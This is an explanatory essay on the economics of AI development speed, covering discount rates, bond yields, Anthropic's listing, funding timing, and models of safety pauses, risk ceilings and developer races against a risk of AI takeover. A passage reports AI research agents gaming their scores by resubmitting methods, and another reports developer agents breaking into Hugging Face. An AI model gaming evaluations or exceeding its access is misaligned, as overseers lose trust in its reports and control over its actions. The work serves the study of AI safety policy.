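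That reply only partly answers the complaint that he ignores future people. Anyone who gives them substantial weight should want a longer delay when waiting makes extinction less likely, and he doesn't calculate how much longer. The simple model also has a problem when it counts only people now alive. It adds up years of life, so it treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Many people who might consider the gamble for themselves would refuse to impose those certain deaths on others.

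Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent, depending on who imposes it and how. He does not recommend a policy.

### Official rates and terms of office

Governments publish the discount rates their officials use. In the United States, the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance for analysing regulations, uses rates of 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate reflects how people trade present for future consumption, and the higher one reflects the return on private investment. A 2023 revision replaced both with 2 percent, but an executive order of January 2025 restored the 2003 version. The British Treasury uses 3.5 percent for most benefits and 1.5 percent for health.

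| Official rate | Value of a benefit of 100 in 5 years | Value of a benefit of 100 in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 3% | 86 | 74 |
| US, 7% | 71 | 51 |
| UK standard, 3.5% | 84 | 71 |
| UK health, 1.5% | 93 | 86 |

The politicians who decide whether to act on such an analysis may have shorter time horizons. Members of the US House of Representatives face voters every two years, and a British government must do so at least every five. Suppose that a House member discounts at 3 percent, has a 90 percent chance of winning each election and values only what happens while in office. A benefit of 100 in five years, two elections away, is worth 70 to that member, equivalent to a discount rate of about 7 percent. If the chance of winning each election is 50 percent, the benefit is worth 22, equivalent to a rate of 36 percent. President Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and the constitution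 bars a third, so a benefit in 2031 could matter to him only through his legacy, his party or his concern for the people affected.

Elections can also push politicians to act sooner. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), data centres became a prominent issue in the November 2026 American midterms, and technology shares fell afterwards because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Voters who object to AI for immediate reasons, such as a data centre near their homes, may lead politicians to support restrictions whose safety benefits come much later.

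The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of what a country will give up when a danger is immediate. Jones estimates that the United States lost economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the same danger ten years away would justify spending about 3 percent of GDP, if the money were equally effective. No government spends anything close to that on AI safety. The comparison is rough, because much of the lost activity came from individuals who chose to stay at home, and Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. But discounting explains only a quarter of the drop from 4 percent to nothing. The rest has to come from short political horizons and doubts about the danger or about how much money can reduce it.

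### What long-term interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a way to test whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in 2023 and developed it in the working paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either expectation should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the simplest version,

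real interest rate = δ + λ + ηg

This is the Ramsey equation with λ, the annual hazard of extinction, added.

The British Treasury uses 0.5 percent for pure time preference (δ) and 1 for η. With those values, 2 percent growth and no extinction hazard imply a real rate of 2.5 percent, roughly what 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid in 2025. Growth of 10 percent would raise the implied rate to 10.5 percent. With 2 percent growth, an extinction hazard of 1 percent a month would raise it to about 14.5 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates across countries tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it turned out well or badly.

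One reply is that the markets may be wrong, because few investors study AI closely and someone who correctly predicts extinction can't collect winnings afterwards. However, an investor who expects either outcome can profit before it arrives by betting that long-term bond prices will fall as others come to agree, or can borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

Another reply is that expecting rapid change from AI may not raise interest rates. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, or are unsure what is coming, may save more. This precautionary saving lowers interest rates and could hide an expectation of rapid change. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. In the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors lowered their estimates of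 growth or danger. If precautionary saving caused the fall, it would instead mean that people came to see rapid change as more likely.

Bond yields are therefore weak evidence about AI timelines, but they do count against impatience as an explanation of investors' behaviour. People who lend for thirty years at a real rate of 2.5 percent are not especially impatient. If they give little weight to a catastrophe in the 2030s, it is more likely because they do not expect one or do not think their savings can prevent it.

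### How investors priced Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). WGCU reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The opening price implied a value of around $2 trillion, and the closing price about $1.75 trillion. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

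Investors paid these prices despite the risks listed in the prospectus and Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. He promised to take as long as safety requires on the morning of the listing, a day after the company had set its price at $83, so that price could not reflect the promise. The first day's trading doesn't show what investors thought of it either, because demand for the shares was also moving the price.

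Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation suggests that shareholders look many years ahead. It is about 22 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. If shareholders require a return of 12 percent a year and receive no dividends, they must expect the company to be worth about $4.7 trillion in a decade. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, put the fair value at $92 a share but warned of "considerable uncertainty" about competition and the economics of AI, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026).

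At the same required return of 12 percent, receiving every future profit one year later would lower the company's value by about 11 percent, or $160 billion, if nothing else changed. That is less than it gained on its first day of trading. Shareholders should accept the delay if it raised their chance of avoiding a total loss from 80 to 90 percent, since 0.9 / 1.12 is slightly more than 0.8. But the calculation assumes that rivals wait too. If they used the year to take Anthropic's customers, the loss could be far larger, and more patient shareholders would object to it at least as much.

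Safety failures can also cost a developer money quickly. WGCU reports that OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the company's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Short-term investors have reason to care about such incidents, but less reason to care about harm that never affects the share price.

### Funders who can spend now or later

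Foundations and wealthy donors who pay for safety research have no customers to lose, and many of them reject pure time preference. They still have to decide when to spend. Suppose that a fund earns a return R over the next year, that there is a chance h that transformative AI arrives in that year and makes later grants useless, and that the amount of safety a dollar buys changes by a fraction i. The fund should spend the next dollar now if

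(1 + R) × (1 − h) × (1 + i) < 1

Over a year with a 7 percent return and a 10 percent chance that AI arrives, spending now is better unless research becomes at least 4 percent more productive. If the fund holds AI shares that return 20 percent, waiting is better unless the productivity of grants falls by more than 7 percent. The rule does not include the funder's pure time preference, because a dollar spent now and a dollar spent later serve the same goal of making the transition safe.

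Philip Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, including *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021), examines how other donors affect when a patient donor should give. If impatient donors are already paying for a cause, a patient donor who contributes today may only replace their money. The patient donor can do more by investing the money and giving it after the others have spent theirs. In that case, a more patient donor would spend less on safety today.

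In *The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model specifically for AI that sets the returns on investment and the growth of research capacity against the chance that human-level AI arrives first. They concluded that funders concerned with AI risk should probably spend more now. Their conclusion differs from Trammell's mainly because a donor to AI safety may have only a few years, rather than the decades that a patient donor to most causes can wait.

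Even with a short deadline, funders have reason to spread out their spending, because the best projects run out and new researchers need training. In Jones's model, moving the danger from twenty years away to five raises the best annual spending from 10.2 to 16.9 percent of GDP, but total spending over the period falls by more than half. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a launch-ready system exists, which is a reason to keep some money in reserve. That money would be of little use without researchers who could start within weeks, so funders would have to pay for their training beforehand.

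### What the public would give up for a delay

Polls show wide support for slowing AI development. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 72 percent of voters wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted it faster. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced technology, 64 percent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. Neither question specified how long a delay would last or what respondents would give up for it, and no well-known survey on AI does, so the answers can't be used to estimate the public's discount rate for later safety.

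Other evidence about how people weigh the distant future is mixed. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant argues from falling birth rates and weak action on climate change that people care mostly about those already alive. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the simplest version of the question. Another participant disagrees, citing nuclear waste rules that cover the coming centuries. Both kinds of behaviour have other causes, such as housing costs for birth rates and fear of a local accident for waste rules.

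The $10 million value of a life better reflects how the public values safety, because economists estimate it largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. But those workers face small, familiar risks. At the same value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death from AI would be worth $100,000, which few households could pay.

A useful survey would include both the benefit and the harm of delay. Researchers might ask whether people would accept getting new medical treatments two years later if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 5 to 3 percent. About 1.5 percent of the world's population dies in two years. Even if an earlier launch would have prevented all those deaths, the 2-point drop in extinction risk would save more of the people now alive, on average, than would die because of the delay. Respondents who refused the delay would be impatient, doubtful of the numbers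 or more concerned about people who are already ill, and researchers could ask a follow-up question to find out which.

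## How much an extra month of safety work is worth

Delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the time to learn how to make later models less dangerous. Safety research is therefore an investment with delayed returns. In his calculations, Bostrom assumes that this research removes a fixed percentage of the risk each year. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single developer and splits the return into parts to work out when another month of delay helps and when it does harm.

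### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The developer's compute doubles every six months and is split among serving customers, capability research (developing stronger models) and safety research (making models safer). At full speed, 45 percent goes to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

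Capability grows at

pace = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the speed-up that comes from using the current model as a researcher. Because of the square root, four times as much compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that φ grows tenfold over the period. By the end of the 18 months, research runs 28 times as fast as at the start, and the developer covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

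Safety research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Another 0.69 units of knowledge therefore halve the hazard. Each month adds

0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)]

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety research. At the usual 5 percent the bracket equals 1, so a year of research adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 units. That cuts the hazard of every later model to e^(−1.03), or 36 percent of what it would have been. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, since developers also learn from studying the models they have released. The other half has steeply diminishing returns. A developer that moved all its compute to safety research, twenty times the usual share, would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

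The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h, is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. The longer such a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. The step hazard, k, is the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that takes twice as long to cover the same range goes through the same steps but spends twice as many months exposed to the state hazard. Going slower reduces the total danger only if S grows enough in the extra time.

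### Where the numbers come from

The scenario comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped each company's risk, the chance would fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

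Gan, an economist, derived the productivity of safety research from the drop from 75 to 40 percent. He assumed that the cap would work like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and solved for the rate of learning that gives 40 percent. The fitted productivity is 0.086 a month. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so this figure depends on another group's guess about the size of the drop.

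The model appears in a series of working papers by Gan alone. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the drafts, and reports that he checked all the output. Other economists can verify the algebra, but that would not make the scenario a forecast. The numbers below depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments being roughly right.

### When another month helps and when it does harm

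The value of a month is the reduction in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay buys. For a developer that pauses and later resumes exactly where it left off, Gan shows that it is

value of a month = m × A − w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of that hazard that the month's safety knowledge removes, and w is the state hazard of the current model. Pausing exposes everyone to the current model for another month, so the extra month has positive value only if mA is greater than w.

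The table applies the formula at four dates in the full-speed scenario, with the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research.

| Month in which the pause starts | Protection (m × A) | Exposure (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent. The value of such a pause falls to zero just before month 16. By month 17, the current model is itself very dangerous and about half of the total hazard has already passed, so pausing for a month then does more harm than good.

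The value of a pause also depends on how the developer uses its compute during it. If the developer moves its capability compute to safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the first month is worth 0.255. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual, and a pause stops being worthwhile about a month earlier.

If researchers learn nothing from safety work, m is zero and a month is worth −w. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 percent. The same pause in month 15 raises it from 75 to 86.5 percent.

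These figures are for a developer whose compute does not grow during the pause. If compute keeps growing, the developer resumes after a year with four times as much and passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. Even a pause in which the developer learns nothing then lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points if it comes at the start, but raises it if it comes after about month 13. This result depends on the assumption that a capability step is no more dangerous when the developer takes it quickly. Many people who worry about pauses expect instead that the unused compute would cause a sudden and dangerous jump once the pause ended.

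A permanent limit on capability research has no such catch-up phase. If the developer learns nothing, a constant limit makes it spend longer at every level of capability and always increases the risk.

### How much impatience it takes to refuse a month

A developer can compare the value of a month with its discount rate. Suppose a developer with no rivals will receive a prize at the end of the takeoff if no catastrophe happens first. Waiting a month reduces the present value of the prize by the monthly discount rate and raises the expected chance of collecting it by the value of the month. The developer should wait if the value of the month is larger than the monthly discount rate.

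The table gives the discount rate at which the first month of a pause stops being worthwhile. Productivity stays at its fitted value, and only the danger of a full-speed takeoff varies.

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Value of the first month | Annual discount rate above which the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.117 | about 300% |
| 25% | 0.024 | 34% |
| 10% | 0.009 | 11% |
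| 5% | 0.004 | 5% |

A developer that accepted the 75 percent figure would need a discount rate higher than any venture investor's to refuse the first extra month of safety work. If it refused, the reason would have to be something other than impatience, such as fear of a rival. At 5 or 10 percent, the median answers that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers, a developer with an ordinary corporate hurdle rate of 15 percent would refuse. So two people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a hasty developer is impatient, even if they have the same information about its finances.

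The calculation counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the developer's own prize. The public would lose far more, so it should accept a delay even when the danger is much lower.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Governments that want to slow AI development may have to promise both to limit risk and to meet a deadline. As an example of a limit, the AI Futures Project suggests that each company should create less than a 1 percent existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors with the same access as employees. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The deadline is needed because a country that slows down too much loses its lead. Gan sets it at 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, and applies it to every level of capability, not only the last.

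Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which the government does not know when it makes them. Gan's example uses a ceiling of 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Cutting it by that factor takes ln(57) = 4.05 units of knowledge, or 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months. The takeoff may last 18 months plus the 12 months of permitted delay, which makes 30. The two promises are therefore compatible at the fitted productivity. If research were half as productive, the developer would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both. The limit is

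17.2 / 30 = 0.57

of the fitted productivity. A government that can't rule out a lower figure has to loosen the ceiling, extend the deadline or find a way to make the final model less dangerous.

The calculation assumes that every chip goes to safety research for the whole period, which leaves none for building the final model, so passing this test does not mean that a workable policy exists.

A monthly ceiling is also a weaker promise than it appears. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the probability at full speed. In Gan's simulations, a developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling uses the full year of delay and still faces a 64.5 percent risk. A developer that devotes fixed shares of its compute to safety (25 percent) and capability research (about 8 percent) reduces the risk to 16 percent with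 the same year of delay. Fixed shares do better here because they build knowledge from the first month, while the ceiling does not restrict the developer until month 13.

The AI Futures Project prefers a risk cap in principle because a cap rewards developers for reducing danger in ways other than slowing down. But it acknowledges that a cap may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research. An assessor who measures this month's risk gives no credit for a method that will protect a model two years away. The government would have to ask in advance whether the developer is learning fast enough to stay under the cap later if it wanted the cap to reward such research.

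### Learning first and then replaying

Gan constructs a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is productive enough. The developer first holds capability at its starting level and puts all its compute into safety research for up to 12 months. It then follows the original development schedule, a year late.

By the second phase, the developer's compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of it provides as much for capability research as half of the original stock would have provided a year earlier. The developer can put the other seven eighths into safety research and still reach every level of capability exactly 12 months late.

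This version works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level, the developer gains 1.96 units of knowledge in the learning year and 2.78 during the replay. The total of 4.74 is more than the 4.05 units in the earlier test, because a developer moving at full pace has to control the step hazard as well as the state hazard. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a developer can keep both promises under any policy.

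The policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe if research productivity is 0.69, and 2 percent if it is at the fitted value. But customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan measures their loss as a percentage of the discounted value of the services they would have received at full speed. Gan also finds versions of the policy with smaller losses for governments that can rely on research being more productive.

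| Version of the policy | Lowest productivity at which it works | Risk at the fitted productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9%, and it breaks the ceiling | 51% | 4.7% |

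The losses look small over five years because compute keeps growing, so most of that period's services come after the takeoff ends. An investor or executive who looks only two years ahead would see the safest version as a complete loss of revenue, although the loss over five years is 13 percent. A longer horizon would help a developer accept the policy, but the developer would also need enough cash to last 30 months. Even Anthropic's reserves after its listing would probably not cover its computing bills for that long.

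Better evidence about productivity makes the promise cheaper. A government that can rule out productivity below the fitted value can use the second version and save about two thirds of the five-year cost. Research that measures how well safety methods work is therefore valuable even when it produces no new method, because it allows a smaller margin for error.

The policy also relies on early knowledge remaining useful for much stronger models. If only half of it carries over, the safest version needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Doubling the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months has a smaller effect, lowering the limit from 0.57 to 0.50 for any policy and from 0.69 to 0.59 for this one. But the longer wait raises the five-year loss to customers from 13 to 43 percent.

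A developer can also do more safety research without delaying anything, by taking compute only from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that if customers gave up services worth about two months of the takeoff, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. The developer should use more of the safety compute early, when most of the danger is still ahead and customers value each chip less. A government worried about rivals might therefore start with customers' compute rather than delay.

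### Research now or research later

Stronger models may be better at safety research, so an extra month may achieve more if the developer saves it for later. The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is much more valuable than time at the beginning, because the risk of going too fast is higher by then and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

Gan uses a model to compare start dates for a 12-month pause in which all capability compute moves to safety research. Starting later could help because research may become more productive as capability rises, and because knowledge gained later has less time to become obsolete. The disadvantage is that there is no extra protection before the pause.

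| Productivity of research at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
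| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even a threefold rise in productivity does not justify waiting if early knowledge keeps its value. When both conditions favour waiting, the developer gains only about 3 percentage points by choosing the best month. It loses more than that by waiting too long, because a pause near the end adds to the risk. A ceiling also limits the choice of month, because the developer must start the pause before first exceeding it.

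The best recent evidence that AI can do safety research is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small model on a single chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see their scores on several tests but not the test questions, and the program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

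For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 people, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same tests. People made proposals for seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150 an hour.

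The contest favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the people could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, do not treat the result as a direct comparison of agents and people. The result is better evidence that agents can easily try many plausible methods than that they have better ideas.

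In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

These results support the idea that AI can make safety research more productive, but they do not show how quickly productivity rises as models improve. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same task to successive generations of models. Even then, they would only have improvements in test scores, and nobody knows how to estimate how much those would lower the chance of catastrophe.

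Some of the findings also favour starting early. The agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they had practised on, and a weaker model improved a stronger one. If safety knowledge carries over that well throughout the takeoff, the first two rows of the table apply, and the pause should start at once. But 4.7 times is a small step compared with the whole takeoff, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

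The agents had the great advantage of a quick and reliable score, which may not exist for the most dangerous faults. A fault that appears only after days of independent work would take many long experiments to observe. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Agents may also cheat. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but a more capable agent trying to hide its cheating would be harder to catch.

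A developer that puts off safety research because it expects AI to do it better soon may be making a sound investment decision, or it may be using that as an excuse for impatience. Its spending on tests would help show which. Automated researchers can work only on faults that someone has already learned to measure, so a developer that sincerely plans to rely on them later has reason to pay for the tests now.

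## How competition makes developers act impatiently

A patient developer with rivals may refuse to spend a month on safety work, even if the return is thirty times its monthly discount rate, because it could lose its lead during the delay. This looks like extreme impatience to outsiders, but the developer values the future just as much as it did before it had rivals.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though under standard investment theory, investors should delay extremely uncertain projects. Tan explains this as a preemption race, in which each side moves early because the other might.

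*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave the first formal account of this pressure. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much care to take. Care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down, so each team gives up some safety for a better chance of finishing first. All of a team's choices happen at a single moment, so the model involves no discounting of later payoffs, and the haste comes from competition alone.

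### What it costs to wait alone

Gan adds time and discounting, which makes it possible to compare the two causes. Three developers go through the takeoff period described earlier. Each picks a fixed share of its compute for capability research and keeps safety research at 5 percent. At the end, each developer has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys everything for all three.

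Suppose B is 50 and Π is 150. If the three developers are equally likely to win, each expects 50 + 150/3 = 100. One of them considers finishing a month later than planned while the others keep to their schedules.

By waiting a month, the developer loses 0.25 to discounting, at Gan's rate of 0.25 percent a month. Gan also assumes that each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. With κ at 0.075, a month's delay lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize of 150 by about 1.7 percentage points, an expected loss of about 2.5. The total loss from waiting is about 2.75.

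The benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Let V be the value of a month, meaning the fall in cumulative hazard if all three developers wait. A developer that waits alone slows only one of the three projects, so the hazard falls by V/3. This protects 100 × V/3 of the developer's own stake. It protects the other two stakes as well, but the developer doesn't count those. It therefore waits only if

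100 × V/3 ≥ 0.25 + 2.5

so V must be at least 0.0825, or 8.25 percent a month.

For N developers with a monthly discount rate r, the same comparison is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

where π is the prize's share of what all the developers expect together, here 150/300 = 0.5. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a racing developer:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule delays every developer by a month, the hazard falls by the full V, and nobody's chance of winning changes because no one gains a head start. Only discounting counts against the delay, so the developers should jointly accept it if V is at least r, the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.

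| Part of the racing threshold | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |

The contest adds 7.5 points even though the developer loses only 2.5 percent of its stake through the lower chance of winning. The developer gets a third of the protection that its delay provides, so the month of delay has to be three times as valuable to make up for any private loss. Because the contest and the hazard externality interact this way, it is difficult to say how much of the race each one causes.

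A developer without rivals would move as fast as one with rivals only if its discount rate were about 170 percent a year, far above even a venture investor's.

### Dividing the blame

A common rule would stretch the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. The table also includes two cases in which Gan removes only one of the two forces. The 37-month figure comes from applying his formula for arrival dates.

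| Case | Smallest value of a month that justifies waiting | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 8.25% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger that its own research adds | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
| They decide separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's speed | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

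If a policy removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If the policy first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. Neither order is more correct, so it would be misleading to say that competition causes 91 percent of the risk.

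The contest also matters less when AI is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest first achieves 69 percent of the improvement and removing it second achieves 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. Below a probability of about 12 percent, Gan can explain the assumed speed without the contest. At 10 percent, a month is worth 0.63 percent to the industry at that speed, but each developer would refuse it because discounting and the hazard externality alone mean it must be worth at least 0.75 percent. Someone who accepts the 5 to 10 percent probability that AI researchers typically give in surveys should therefore attribute the speed more to the hazard externality than to the contest.

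Another weakness of the figure for the contest is that Gan did not measure how much a head start helps a developer win customers. He assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, calculated that a month is worth 8.25 percent at that speed, and chose κ so that the contest would account for whatever discounting and the hazard externality did not. The contest's part therefore depends on the discount rate he assumed. The next table varies that rate while keeping the speed of the race fixed.

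| Discount rate per year | Discounting | Hazard externality | Remainder assigned to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1.67 | 5.75 |
| 15% | 1.25 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| 30% | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.75 |

The last three columns are in percent a month. With a corporate hurdle rate of 15 percent a year, the contest makes up more than half of the threshold. With a venture investor's rate of 30 percent a year, it makes up less than a tenth. At 33 percent a year, three developers would race at full speed even if being first brought no reward. Impatience would not fully explain their speed, because a single developer with the same discount rate would take about 37 months instead of 18. Without evidence about developers' actual discount rates, an observer can't tell whether a race comes from a strong contest between patient companies or a weak one between impatient companies.

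If Gan's 3 percent is right, eliminating developers' impatience would achieve very little. Setting r to zero would lower the racing threshold only from 8.25 to 7.5 percent. Developers would still put between 25 and 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would stay between 66 and 75 percent.

### When safety work or restraint speeds up rivals

Requiring developers to do more safety research helps less if they can still choose their speed. Safer research makes each month of delay less valuable, so developers go faster. In Gan's calculations, raising everyone's safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute increases the capability share from 50 to 59 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a safety share of 25 percent, developers put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability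 of catastrophe is 53.6 percent. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4.1 percent.

One developer also cannot achieve much by slowing down alone. If one of the three adopts the speed that would be best under a common rule, its rivals lower their capability share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but this reduction is only a little over a quarter of what binding all three would achieve.

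The rivals' reaction depends on how large the prize is compared with the business that each developer keeps anyway. When one developer slows slightly, the others become more likely to win. They slow down too if the prize is large, because they now have more to protect, but speed up if it is small, to take advantage of their better chances. With three developers, the reaction changes when the prize is worth three times the business, which is exactly the ratio that Gan assumes. His model therefore gives little support to a general claim that one developer's restraint makes rivals slow down, or that it makes them speed up.

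Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. They would all advance together, so no one could win by moving first, and anyone who sped up the shared research would face all the danger this added. The threshold would fall back to r, as under a common rule. Real publication would fall short of this because developers would keep some findings private or release them late. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

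### More developers

Adding developers raises the threshold because each one then accounts for a smaller part of the total danger and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. Gan's results below use the same κ and the same ratio of prize to business.

| Number of developers | Racing threshold per month | Compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
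| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures assume that a fourth developer adds no danger by itself, so the industry's hazard stays the same if everyone keeps to the old speed. If each new project instead adds its own full share, individual developers may slow down as the industry grows beyond three, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each one expects and a head start is worth less. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

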